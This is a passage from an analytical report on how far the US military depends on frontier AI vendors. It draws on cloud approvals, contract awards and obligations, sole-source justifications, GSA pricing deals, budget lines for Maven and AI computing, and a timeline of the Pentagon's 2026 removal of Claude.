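FedRAMP lists the services it covers in a public online marketplace. DISA keeps a catalog of its own approvals, including those at Level 6, but outsiders can't read it because the site requires a military access card. Security reviewers use the catalog to confirm that any cloud service holding classified data is listed at Level 6, according to STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024). Access to it would therefore answer much of an outsider's question about which services are approved for classified networks.

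FedRAMP's marketplace does not list clouds built only for the Pentagon, because they are not eligible for it. Individual organizations' authorizations to operate are even harder to find, and there seems to be no public register of approvals under the intelligence directive.

The remaining source is vendors' own announcements. When a vendor names the approving agency, the level and the month, the claim is probably true, since the agency would notice a false one. But vendors choose when to announce an approval. Microsoft, for example, announced its Level 6 approval about ten weeks after DISA granted it. Vendors also have little reason to announce that an approval has expired, so a list built from press releases will tend to include services that are no longer available.

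Such a list can also miss models that agencies use quietly. Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the government's ban on the company. If those reports are right, an official list of the Pentagon's preferred suppliers would have omitted a model the agency was using.

The Pentagon could help by publishing how many different vendors' models are approved at each level. This would reveal little that the companies do not already advertise, and nothing about what the models are used for.

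### Why a longer list can deepen dependence on the whole group

In its comments on both the May agreements and the August launches, the Pentagon promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock," as Vincent reported of the latter. More approved vendors do make the loss of any one of them less serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing any given vendor. It also has a one-in-fifty chance of an event that stops all frontier models at once, such as a new law or the discovery of a security flaw that they all share. If the vendors' departures are otherwise independent, the yearly chance of being left with no model is:

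one vendor: 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 11.8%

three vendors: 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.1³) ≈ 2.1%

Adding two vendors removes most of the risk. A fourth vendor would barely help, because the shared event accounts for about 95% of the remaining risk. If the agency gives AI six times as much of its work because it has three models, it can expect to lose slightly more work than it did with one vendor (6 × 2.1% = 12.6%).

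The agency may also end up with less choice than the list suggests. Michael said that the models "each have different attributes depending on the mission," and a defense official told Nextgov/FCW that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. Matching each task to the best model is sensible, but after a year, the prompts and staff habits for each task may fit only one of the three models. The agency would then depend on a single vendor again for each task. To prevent a similar problem, Hegseth's memo tells program managers to insist on open interfaces, which let outside companies connect new components without the main contractor's help. Even with open interfaces, the agency would still have to retune its prompts when it changed models.

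A useful count of substitutes would therefore cover one task on one network and include only other vendors' models that are approved for that network, already installed on it, and have passed a test on that task. By that standard, the public record shows no ready substitute for Claude in Maven in January 2026, even though OpenAI's models had the security approval. Michael's account suggests that in September there was at least one substitute for some tasks, since both ChatGPT and Grok were in use.

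To judge dependence on frontier vendors as a group, an observer has to count the ways of doing the task that no frontier vendor could take away. One is to use staff who still know the manual method. Another might be to use an open model, if the agency keeps its own copy and can run it on its own computers. In May, Michael described open-source models as "a new effort here at the department."

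## Contract awards

A US agency that wants to buy from one company without competition usually has to explain in writing why no other supplier could meet its needs. If the explanation is sincere, the agency is admitting that it has no substitute. The large sums in contract announcements get more press attention but are a much weaker sign of dependence.

### How agencies buy AI

| Route | How the agency picks the supplier | What outsiders can usually see |
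| --- | --- | --- |
| Competed contract | Companies bid against each other | Winner, price and often the number of bids |
| Sole-source contract | The agency names one company | Winner, price and a written justification, often with blacked-out passages |
| Other transaction agreement | The agency invites proposals for a prototype, outside most procurement rules | Winner, value and a sentence or two on the purpose |
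| Production follow-on | The agency stays with the company that built the prototype | Winner and price, but no new competition |
| Enterprise license | One agreement covers many offices, which then place orders | The overall ceiling and individual orders |
| Integrator or reseller | The agency buys from a company that supplies someone else's model | The integrator or reseller, and often nothing about the model's maker |

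An agency can hold a competition for a contract and receive only one offer. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), a list of one day's awards, describes a $172 million engineering contract with BAE Systems as a competitive acquisition that drew one offer. The number of offers is therefore more informative than the word "competitive," especially when a contract comes up for renewal.

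Congress exempted other transaction agreements from most procurement rules partly to attract companies that do not normally work for the military. If a company won a competition to build a prototype and the prototype succeeded, the Pentagon can give that company a production contract without asking for new bids. The only competition may therefore happen before anyone knows how useful the product will be or how hard it will be to replace.

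Purchases through resellers and integrators are the hardest to trace. *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, a sales page from the reseller Carahsoft, tells agencies to contact Carahsoft for a price on Google's Gemini. An agency that orders this way has Carahsoft as its contractor, so a search for Google's contracts can miss the purchase. Spending on Claude's use in Maven, through Palantir, is similarly hard to trace. A Reuters story in Air Force Times put the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts at more than $1 billion, but public contract records do not show how much of that money, if any, went to Anthropic.

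### The four $200 million agreements

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling" (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is the most an agreement may pay. At signing, the government had obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 to each company. The four obligations came to about $8 million, or 1% of the $800 million in ceilings. News reports often gave only the ceilings. For example, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported contracts worth up to $200 million each and did not mention the obligations.

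A tiny obligation on the first day is normal. The same July list includes a $464 million contract to maintain an Air Force base, with an initial obligation of $15,000. The amounts an agency adds later are more revealing. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that OpenAI's agreement was due to end in about a year, whereas many big Pentagon IT contracts spread their headline value over several years or a decade. That schedule suggested that the Pentagon might commit the money quickly, but it seems not to have done so. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record on OpenAI's agreement, still showed $2.0 million in obligations at its last update on March 31, 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999.

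The agreement is listed at $200 million in the announcement but $2 million in the database, probably because the database figure leaves out work that the Pentagon could still order but had not. HigherGov's records for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and a company called AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*) also show $2.0 million each. These records date from August 2025, a month after signing, so they don't show later spending. AIQ Phase is apparently xAI under another name, because its award is the only one of the four left after the others are matched to the other three companies.

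An agency can commit more money under a small award than under a large one. In October 2025, US Cyber Command signed a separate $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training" and obligated the full amount at once, according to HigherGov. That is more than the Pentagon committed in the first nine months of the much better-known agreement.

An observer would not have seen the Pentagon's dependence on Claude from either the contract ceiling or the amount obligated. The Pentagon later said it was relying on that one model for its classified work in early 2026, yet its direct agreement with Anthropic showed an obligation of only $2.0 million. This fits Pfeffer and Salancik's point that a resource can be cheap but critical.

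Federal records list all four agreements as competitively awarded prototypes, so any that succeed could lead to production contracts without new bids. A large production award to one of the four companies would be a much stronger sign than these agreements that the Pentagon had settled on a vendor.

### Palantir's contracts

Maven has already moved from a competitive contract to a sole-source one. Palantir won the original development contract competitively in September 2020, with a ceiling of about $91 million. In May 2024 it received a five-year production contract with a ceiling of $480 million, which HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012* lists as a sole-source follow-on to a successful prototype. The first order was for $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million, to $1.275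 billion.

| Award | Ceiling or potential value | Obligation | Share obligated | Record last updated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI prototype | $200 million | $2.0 million | 1% | March 2026 |
| Anthropic prototype | $200 million | $2.0 million | 1% | August 2025 |
| OpenAI, for Cyber Command | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | 100% | October 2025 |
| Maven production contract | $1,275 million | $293 million or $329 million | 23% or 26% | September 2025 |

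HigherGov's record of the Maven contract gives two totals. When the record was last updated, about 26% of the contract's five years had passed, which put spending roughly in line with the new ceiling. At that pace, the original $480 million would have lasted about two years. A ceiling that officials have to raise early is better evidence of growing reliance than one that was high from the start. Here it is evidence of reliance on Palantir, because the record does not separate the language model from the rest of the software.

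The Army has also put much of its other Palantir business into one agreement. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) reports that the Army merged 75 prime contracts and subcontracts into an enterprise license worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army does not have to spend that much, and buying in bulk may well get it a better price. But each of the old contracts would have come up for renewal, when the buyer could have compared suppliers or asked for new terms. If the contracts had run for three years on average (a guess), about 25 would have come up for renewal each year.

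Palantir also won $27 million in fiscal 2025 through commercial solutions openings, a faster, simplified way to buy innovative technology that is supposed to attract new companies. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reports that this was 40% of the unclassified money spent this way, which implies a total of only about $68 million. One CDAO award accounted for $19.6 million of Palantir's share.

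Some parts of the Pentagon have been reluctant to buy commercial products. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency refused to consider one for modernizing its data analytics system, and Palantir filed a protest, arguing that the refusal was wasteful and illegal. Such protests are useful to outsiders because a company that wants the work has an incentive to describe the substitutes an agency has ignored.

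### What a sole-source justification admits

Procurement rules let an agency skip competition when only one responsible company can meet its needs. For some follow-on contracts, the agency can also argue that a new supplier would duplicate costs the government could not recover, or would cause unacceptable delays. These arguments are close to a legal claim that switching costs are too high.

The fullest public example is the redacted notice behind the $13 million Maven purchase of 2023, Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023). An Army contracting officer prepared it in April 2023 to buy five months of Maven licenses, along with Palantir engineers to support them. It gives several reasons for not considering anyone else:

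- Maven runs on Palantir's proprietary platform, so the military needs a license for that platform.
- Competing systems would need "dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data integrations."
- Another company would have to develop an entirely new system, causing "several years of delays."
- Palantir has more than 800 patents on the platform, so only its staff can support the software.

The document also states that the government owns no rights to the code Palantir developed under the original contract. It kept its own data and some rights to models and code that it had supplied and Palantir had modified. The government could therefore take its data to another company, but not Palantir's software for using that data.

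The second and third reasons are rough estimates of the rebuilding work and the switching time. If the estimate of "several years" was right, the Pentagon depended far more on Palantir in 2023 than it later did on Claude, which took a little over seven months to remove. That estimate covers all of Maven, though, and was made before Claude reached classified networks.

The patent argument is weaker because patents can stop a rival from copying a product, but they don't show that nobody else could learn to support it.

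There are also signs that the Army chose Palantir partly for convenience. The document says that, given the urgency, it was best to work "with an experienced vendor whose proprietary platform has been demonstrated as successful." That is a reason to prefer Palantir, but it doesn't show that no other vendor could do the job. The document also calls competition infeasible because Palantir was the only supplier on the purchasing agreement the Army was using.

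The result was almost inevitable because the purchase covered five months, and no company could build a replacement for Maven in that time. The Army could have used the same argument for every later five-month purchase. A fairer test would have been whether to start paying someone to develop an alternative. The document does say that officials were looking for other companies and would survey the market again before buying more. About a year later, the $480 million production contract received one bid.

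Still, the market research was substantive. Officials held weekly meetings with vendors and recurring meetings with developers of large language models over about two years. They also reviewed government systems and found one that could potentially meet the requirement, but rejected it. The names of that system and the vendors are redacted, so outsiders cannot ask the vendors or those responsible for the system whether they agree with the officials' assessment.

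Contracting officers have reasons to overstate the case for awarding a contract without competition. A competition takes months, the losers may protest, and users often already know which product they want. Under the rules, preferring a vendor is not enough to avoid a competition, so an official who merely prefers one has to claim that no other will do. A justification therefore deserves more weight when it includes a checkable estimate, such as the number of data connections or the months needed to replace them.

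The database category for such purchases is weak evidence of dependence by itself. HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W9128Z25FA010* records that DISA bought "evaluation licenses" for Palantir's platform through the Army's enterprise agreement, and lists as the reason that the government believes only one company can provide the product. But an agency that is still evaluating software does not yet depend on it. The State Department's *Brand Name Justification* (2025), a related form, sought approval to limit a department-wide purchasing agreement to Palantir products.

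In August 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, told officials to buy up to $243.9 million of Palantir's services without competition by the end of March 2027. His memo had the subject line "Funding Palantir," according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* that the memo ordered agencies to find uses for the software and did not address the required justifications. The products are undisclosed, and officials would not answer many of the questions about them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026). The memo is poor evidence of existing dependence, because staff who needed the software would not have to be told to find uses for it. But it could easily create dependence, much as the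 electricity planners Collingridge described created the demand they had predicted.

A justification that named a model maker would be more directly useful than one about Palantir. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) links to coverage reporting that the health department, which was disabling Claude in March 2026, had made a sole-source award to Anthropic by October. The department's stated reasons for the award would be worth comparing with the alternatives it told staff in the spring to look for.

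### Deals for a dollar or less

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged a series of nearly free AI offers in 2025 under a program called OneGov. In August, GSA (2025) announced that all three branches of government could have Claude for $1. The next month, GSA (2025) announced xAI's Grok at $0.42 per agency. OpenAI charged $1 per agency and Google $0.47. (FedScoop's reporters describe Anthropic's price as $1 per user.)

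An agency with 50,000 Gemini users would have paid 47 cents for the year, whether those users ignored the tool or could no longer work without it. OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements, but access is an even weaker measure of dependence than the user counts for GenAI.mil.

Google's offer also included deployment and training, according to Carahsoft. Where the training is specific to Gemini, Google is in effect funding instruction that makes a later switch to another vendor more expensive.

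*Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA claims savings of $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. GSA probably calculated the savings by comparing promotional prices with list prices. If so, the figure also roughly indicates what the government might have to pay once the promotions end.

In September 2026 OpenAI replaced its $1 price with discounted usage-based pricing through 2028, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). GSA promised "stable, discounted pricing," but an agency's bill can still be unpredictable if its use varies. Anthropic kept its $1 price until the end of October, then began charging by the amount of text its models process, at a 40% discount. Wilkinson cites an analyst's warning that a few heavy users can account for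 a disproportionate share of the cost.

Google has kept its price so far. Carahsoft had told customers that the offer "expires strictly on September 30, 2026," but Google has extended it twice, most recently to the end of February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Each extension gives agencies more time to get used to Gemini without having to consider its real price.

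Suppose an office's use of Claude would cost $1 million a year at list price. With the 40% discount it now owes $600,000, after paying almost nothing the year before. If the office cuts its use by 90%, most of that use was for convenience. If it cuts other spending to cover the bill, it probably needs the tool, or at least thinks it does. The end of a promotion is one of the few times ordinary spending data can help measure dependence. The new prices took effect only in fall 2026, so it is too early to see how agencies have responded.

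In Britain, a civilian government agreement with Google also combines new technology with staff training. Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation* describes a plan to replace decades-old systems, including those behind police forces, and a large program to train public servants. In return, Google may not train its AI models on government data. The agreement does not cover the armed forces, so it is weak evidence about British military dependence. It does show that a government can obtain a condition while the vendor is still trying to win its business. But a police force that replaces an old supplier with Google may end up just as dependent on Google.

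### What the databases leave out

Three federal sites hold most of the public records. SAM.gov publishes notices and justifications, the Federal Procurement Data System records individual contract actions, and USAspending combines spending records with subcontract reports. Defense contract records normally reach the public about 90 days late, for security reasons. During the February 2026 dispute, the latest defense records available to the public would have been from November 2025.

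Justifications can also appear late, and they soon become inactive. SAM.gov posted *Data-as-a-Service Platform* (2024), a justification for a Palantir data platform, two weeks after the award and marked it inactive 30 days later. *Limited Source Justification* (2024), which covers licenses for Palantir's Gotham, appeared five days after the award and also became inactive after 30 days. Anyone tracking these documents would benefit from saving copies.

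Published contract records can be confusing. HigherGov describes the Maven production contract as both "full & open" and sole source. Maven spending is also split between contracts, so a total based only on the production contract would be incomplete. For example, HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W519TC26F0043* lists a $3.2 million order for Maven in January 2026 under the Army's enterprise agreement.

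Contract data can omit classified agreements altogether. Google has confirmed a contract to supply AI for classified networks but has not discussed the details, according to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. The most critical uses of a model are therefore likely to have the least contract data.

Subcontract data is perhaps the largest gap for anyone studying AI vendors, though it can be revealing when companies report it. Poulson used subcontract and budget records to show that Maven draws on sources ranging from satellite images to social media, but he could not tell from public records what Amazon and Microsoft were still doing on the project. The record for the Maven production contract lists "No Subcontracting Possibilities," even though Claude later ran inside the system. That entry concerns a formal subcontracting plan, and licensing a model for Palantir's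 own product may not count as subcontracting.

After blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on the company's products, according to Air Force Times. The order suggests that the Pentagon, too, could not get this information from its own contract records.

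## Budget documents

A budget shows what an agency plans to keep paying for, beyond what it has already contracted to buy. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $2 billion for the budget line that includes Maven, and it plans to ask for almost as much every year until 2031. Other AI requests in the same budget are far larger, but most of that money is for drones, data centers and chips, and the Pentagon wants nearly all of it as a one-time payment.

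### From request to appropriation

The Pentagon sent Congress the details of its budget request for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, on April 21. The request consists of thousands of line items, each with a title and an amount. A justification sheet shows what each line would buy, what it cost in earlier years and what the Pentagon expects to request for it in the following four years. Those later figures come from the Pentagon's five-year plan and are not binding.

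Congress then passes one law authorizing programs and another appropriating the money. Afterwards, the Pentagon can move small sums between budget lines without asking Congress. The Senate Appropriations Committee's guidance for fiscal 2026 puts the limit at $15 million. Spending as small as the $2 million first committed to Anthropic may therefore never appear in the budget.

Unusually, the Pentagon wants $350 billion of its $1.45 trillion request for 2027 as "mandatory" funding, which Congress would provide through a budget procedure called reconciliation instead of the annual appropriations act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the Pentagon's acting comptroller said this money was for things that were "kind of a one-time plus up." A request for annual appropriations is therefore better evidence of a lasting commitment than a mandatory request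 of the same size.

### Becoming a program of record

New military technology often starts with prototype funding, which runs out unless someone finds more. The Department of Defense divides its research budget into eight categories, including one for prototypes and another for developing systems already in operation. A program of record has a more secure place in the budget. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Maven would get a dedicated funding line and a place in the five-year plan. After that, the program continues by default unless officials decide to cut it.

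The new status also gives Maven an office to run it and argue for it. In a March 9 memo, Deputy Secretary Feinberg moved the system's administration from NGA, the satellite imagery agency, to a program office under CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. He set almost two dozen tasks to complete by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). One was to move all Maven contracts to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

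Established programs also acquire supporters in Congress, who may keep funding them even when the Pentagon wants to stop. The Pentagon requested no money to buy the E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft, in 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee both proposed funding it. Maven has no assembly line in any member's district, so its support would more likely come from the commanders who use it. Northern Command has already told DefenseScoop that Maven's new status will bring "long-term stability and dedicated resources."

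A budget line can also make it easier to impose terms, because it gives Congress specific funds to withhold. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would restrict money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's drone office, until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier laws required. Congress could restrict Maven's funding in the same way over, for example, an overdue audit, at least while the threat is still believable.

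### Maven's line

Maven's funding is in a budget line called Mission Command Applications. The figures below come from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Over $103 million | Planned spending |
| 2026 | Over $240 million | Planned spending |
| 2027 | Over $2 billion | Requested |
| 2028 to 2031 | Over $1.9 billion a year | Planned requests |

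The 2027 request is about eight times the previous year's figure, and the five years from 2027 total at least $9.6 billion. More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 money would expand access to Maven. That one-year sum exceeds the ceiling of Palantir's five-year production contract. The budget documents attribute the increase to the move "from rapidly deployed product to program of record."

The Pentagon's list of mandatory requests has no line for Maven, so this money must be in the annual budget. That makes the request strong evidence that the Pentagon means to keep Maven, but it provides little information about the language model inside, because the published descriptions do not name one. The line pays for licenses, engineering support, cloud computing and outside companies that build applications on Maven. Paying these companies adds suppliers, but it also ties more of the military's software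 to Palantir's platform.

The Pentagon's commitment to the platform is also separate from its commitment to the model inside it. Feinberg signed his memo making the platform permanent ten days after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, while the Pentagon was removing the model.

### The $54.6 billion for autonomy

The largest figure in the Pentagon's budget request that could be mistaken for AI spending is $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group received $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), so the requested amount is about 240 times as large. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the group replaces the Replicator drone initiative, and DefenseScoop (2026) found officials "tight-lipped" about what the group does.

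The Pentagon itself files most of this money under drones. A slide in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and for defenses against other countries' drones. The remaining $1 billion is in the annual budget. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) splits the $53.6 billion into five parts:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems for use in the air, on land and at sea
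- $14.4 billion for defenses against drones at more than 250 sites
- $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and thousands of containers
- $4.5 billion for software that lets autonomous systems work together
- $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and upkeep

If frontier AI vendors get any of this money, it would most plausibly come from the $4.5 billion for software. That sum covers "intent-based tasking," which presumably means that an operator states a goal and the software works out instructions for the drones. A language model might help with that, but so might other kinds of software, and much of the money would go to control systems and testing. If a tenth of the $4.5 billion went to frontier vendors (a guess), they would receive $450 million, less than 1% of the $54.6 billion. The Pentagon keeps further details classified, so the true share could be higher.

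### AI Arsenal

The Pentagon also requested $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal, a plan to build secure data centers and fill them with AI chips and supercomputers. A Pentagon official described it as "government-owned AI infrastructure" in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The money would go mainly to builders and chip suppliers.

A government-owned data center could in principle run any vendor's model, or an open one that no vendor can withdraw. Owning one would make the Pentagon less dependent on cloud providers, and could let it switch models faster if several were already installed. But frontier vendors would still own their models, and the extra computing power could deepen the Pentagon's dependence on them as a group.

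AI Arsenal is the largest part of a $46 billion request for "sovereign AI infrastructure." The other $16.5 billion would go to DISA, the Pentagon's network agency. The mandatory overview says that the $46 billion includes some computing that contractors own and operate, but it doesn't say how much. If one of those contractors were Google, which sells both cloud services and models, the Pentagon might find it harder to run a competitor's model on Google's computers.

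Frontier vendors are most likely to earn income from a smaller item, the $6.8 billion that the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists for putting commercial and in-house AI into the military's systems and workflows. That money could pay for model licenses, but also for integrators' fees and the Pentagon's own software.

| Request | Amount | Frontier vendors' likely share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | Very small |
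| AI Arsenal | $29.5 billion | Little directly |
| Other "sovereign" computing | $16.5 billion | Unclear; some may go to vendors that also own data centers |
| Integrating commercial and in-house AI | $6.8 billion | Probably the largest, but unpublished |
| Maven and the Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | Indirect, through Palantir |

AI Arsenal's justification sheet in the Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) gives little detail for a $29.5 billion request. It has one paragraph on the request, with no cost breakdown, and doesn't specify a vendor, site or number of chips. The same book breaks a $1.2 million request for office technology into two costs.

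The same book suggests that the Pentagon has not yet planned for AI Arsenal's costs after the initial purchase. The program shares a budget line with several small programs, and the five-year plan gives that whole line about $1.2 billion for 2028 through 2031. AI chips age quickly, so a $29.5 billion fleet would need far more to stay current. The Pentagon may intend to ask for more one-time money or to cover the costs from other accounts.

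### What Congress has done so far

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a defense appropriations act for the fiscal year that began in October. A stopgap law was in force, apparently until December 11 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Stopgaps normally hold programs to about the previous year's rate, so Maven's budget line would get around $240 million a year instead of $2 billion unless Congress made an exception.

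The full House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee all backed the annual $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group over the summer, according to the Congressional Research Service. None of their bills includes money for AI Arsenal, because the Pentagon requested all of that money through reconciliation. Congress still had not finished reconciliation in late October, according to *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026).

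In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to the whole approach. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* points out that stopgap laws do not extend reconciliation money, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The committee's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into the annual budget.

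Drones benefited from that move. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, includes an additional $3 billion for the autonomy group's work. If that comes on top of the $1 billion already in the annual request, the total is about 7% of the $54.6 billion. The summary's opening list of priorities includes drones, munitions and shipbuilding, but not AI computing. The November 15 version of the bill was still a committee draft, and the Senate could change it.

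The two largest requests had produced very little money by early December, and spending was tens of billions of dollars below the April figures.

### The missing line for GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil has far more users than Maven but is much harder to find in the budget. Neither the list of mandatory requests nor the procurement book for the Secretary's office has a line for it. Its absence is only weak evidence that the Pentagon sees the platform as temporary, because the money may come from an operating account, where budget lines are very broad. For example, $12.3 billion of the "sovereign" computing request is in a line called "Defense Information Systems Agency."

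GenAI.mil's funding could also be part of a research program with a general title, possibly the $500 million in extra money for "pace setting projects," which include AI-enabled intelligence reporting and automated maintenance. A separate line for GenAI.mil in the fiscal 2028 request, with funding planned through 2032, would be a much clearer sign that the Pentagon meant to keep the platform.

### How far to trust the documents

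"AI" covers very different kinds of spending in these documents. Greenberg Traurig reports a total of $58.5 billion for AI and for linking the military's sensors and weapons. That total includes $46 billion for computing, so it cannot also include the $54.6 billion autonomy request. A journalist could therefore put the Pentagon's AI request at $29.5 billion, $58.5 billion or, by adding the autonomy money, $113 billion. All three figures have a basis in the request, but none measures spending on frontier models.

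Public budget documents omit some of the most relevant details. The request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence," with the details classified. The procurement book also lists $3.7 million for "advanced intelligence capabilities," with no justification beyond a note that the request is classified. The United States publishes one total for national intelligence programs and one for military intelligence programs. An agency like the NSA could double its spending on language models without noticeably changing either total.

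Budget documents also come late. The April 2026 books report actual spending only through fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, five months before the dispute with Anthropic. Actual spending for the year in which the Pentagon removed Claude should first appear in the 2028 request, due in 2027. Maven's large budget increase came after every regional command was already using it. For an observer trying to tell whether there is still time to set terms, a new budget line mostly confirms a reliance that developed earlier.

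Even a permanent budget line doesn't show whether the supplier can be replaced. The Pentagon could fund Mission Command Applications until 2031 and change the language model every year, or spend the same money on a system that works properly with only one model. A justification sheet would be more informative if it listed money for testing a second model on the same tasks, or for moving the military's workflows off Palantir's platform.

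## What happened when a vendor was removed or withdrew

The evidence covered so far only suggests how hard a vendor would be to replace, but in 2026 the Pentagon replaced one, taking a little over seven months to stop using Claude. Researchers can treat the removal as a natural experiment. Several people publicly forecast how long it would take, and anyone can now compare those forecasts, and the signals that were public before the break, with what happened.

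The Pentagon's removal of Claude is an imperfect test of dependence, because its reliance on the model helped cause the break. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) retells Emil Michael's account from a March podcast. After US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic has called the question routine. Michael took it as a sign that the military might lose access, and told Hegseth. The Pentagon's leaders then realized, he said, that they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative." Michael then contacted OpenAI, and xAI had signed up for classified work by the time of the break. This head start probably made the removal faster than it would have been if nobody had worried about losing the vendor.

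### The course of the removal

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 27 | President Trump orders all agencies to stop using Claude and gives the military six months | 0 |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk | 4 |
| March 5 | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives units 180 days | 6 |
| March 17 | The Pentagon's AI chief expects to need more than a month to begin | 18 |
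| March 26 | The California court suspends the order and one of the two designations | 27 |
| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington leaves the other designation in force | 40 |
| August 27 | The six months end; the California court rules for Anthropic | 181 |
| September 1 | The 180 days end | 186 |
| September 10 | Michael says about 90% has moved | 195 |
| September 25 | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon | 210 |
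| October 5 | The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, according to the BBC | 220 |
| October 11 | Palantir's technology chief says Claude has "already been replaced" | 226 |

The removal continued despite the March injunction. The injunction barred the government from enforcing the president's order and the first designation, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California said the Pentagon could still move to other vendors. The second designation also remained in force.

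Claude stayed in use during the Iran campaign. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products supporting operations there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* described the model as still in use in the campaign at the time of the April ruling. If Stanley was right, the transition began no earlier than about April 17. The White House's count of 13,000 targets covers the first 38 days of the war, through about April 7, so the military still had Claude during the heaviest bombing.

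Maven, probably the system that losing a language model would have hurt most, switched before much of the rest. Vincent reported that Michael said on September 10 that Maven's transition had finished "months ago." If that means at least two months, Maven was running on other models by about July 10. Together with Stanley's estimate, that date implies the switch itself took at most twelve weeks. Palantir had one large system to convert and a team of engineers to do it, while the remaining work was probably scattered across many offices. Maven's twelve weeks may be more relevant to judging dependence than the seven months for the whole Pentagon, because the difficulty of leaving a vendor depends mainly on how long the most critical work is at risk.

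These figures are rough. Michael did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or tasks, and neither he nor Palantir has published a list of what moved and when.

The removal was also narrower than the February announcements suggested. Government lawyers told the California court that the first designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The California opinion also cites news reports that the NSA began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model around April. If those reports are right, the NSA was adopting an Anthropic model while the rest of the Pentagon was removing one. It is unclear whether the October claims that the removal was complete cover Mythos.

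### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Who made it | What it timed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes | Scientific American | Installing another model | Plausible, but a small part of the job |
| More than a month | Stanley | Getting ready to start | Fits the later dates |
| "Months" | An unnamed contractor | Recertifying systems | Fits |
| Six months | The February orders | The whole removal | More than a month too short |
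| 12 to 18 months | Joe Saunders, a security executive | Certifying a replacement system | Apparently too long |
| By the end of September | Michael, on September 10 | The last tenth | Met, or missed by less than a week |

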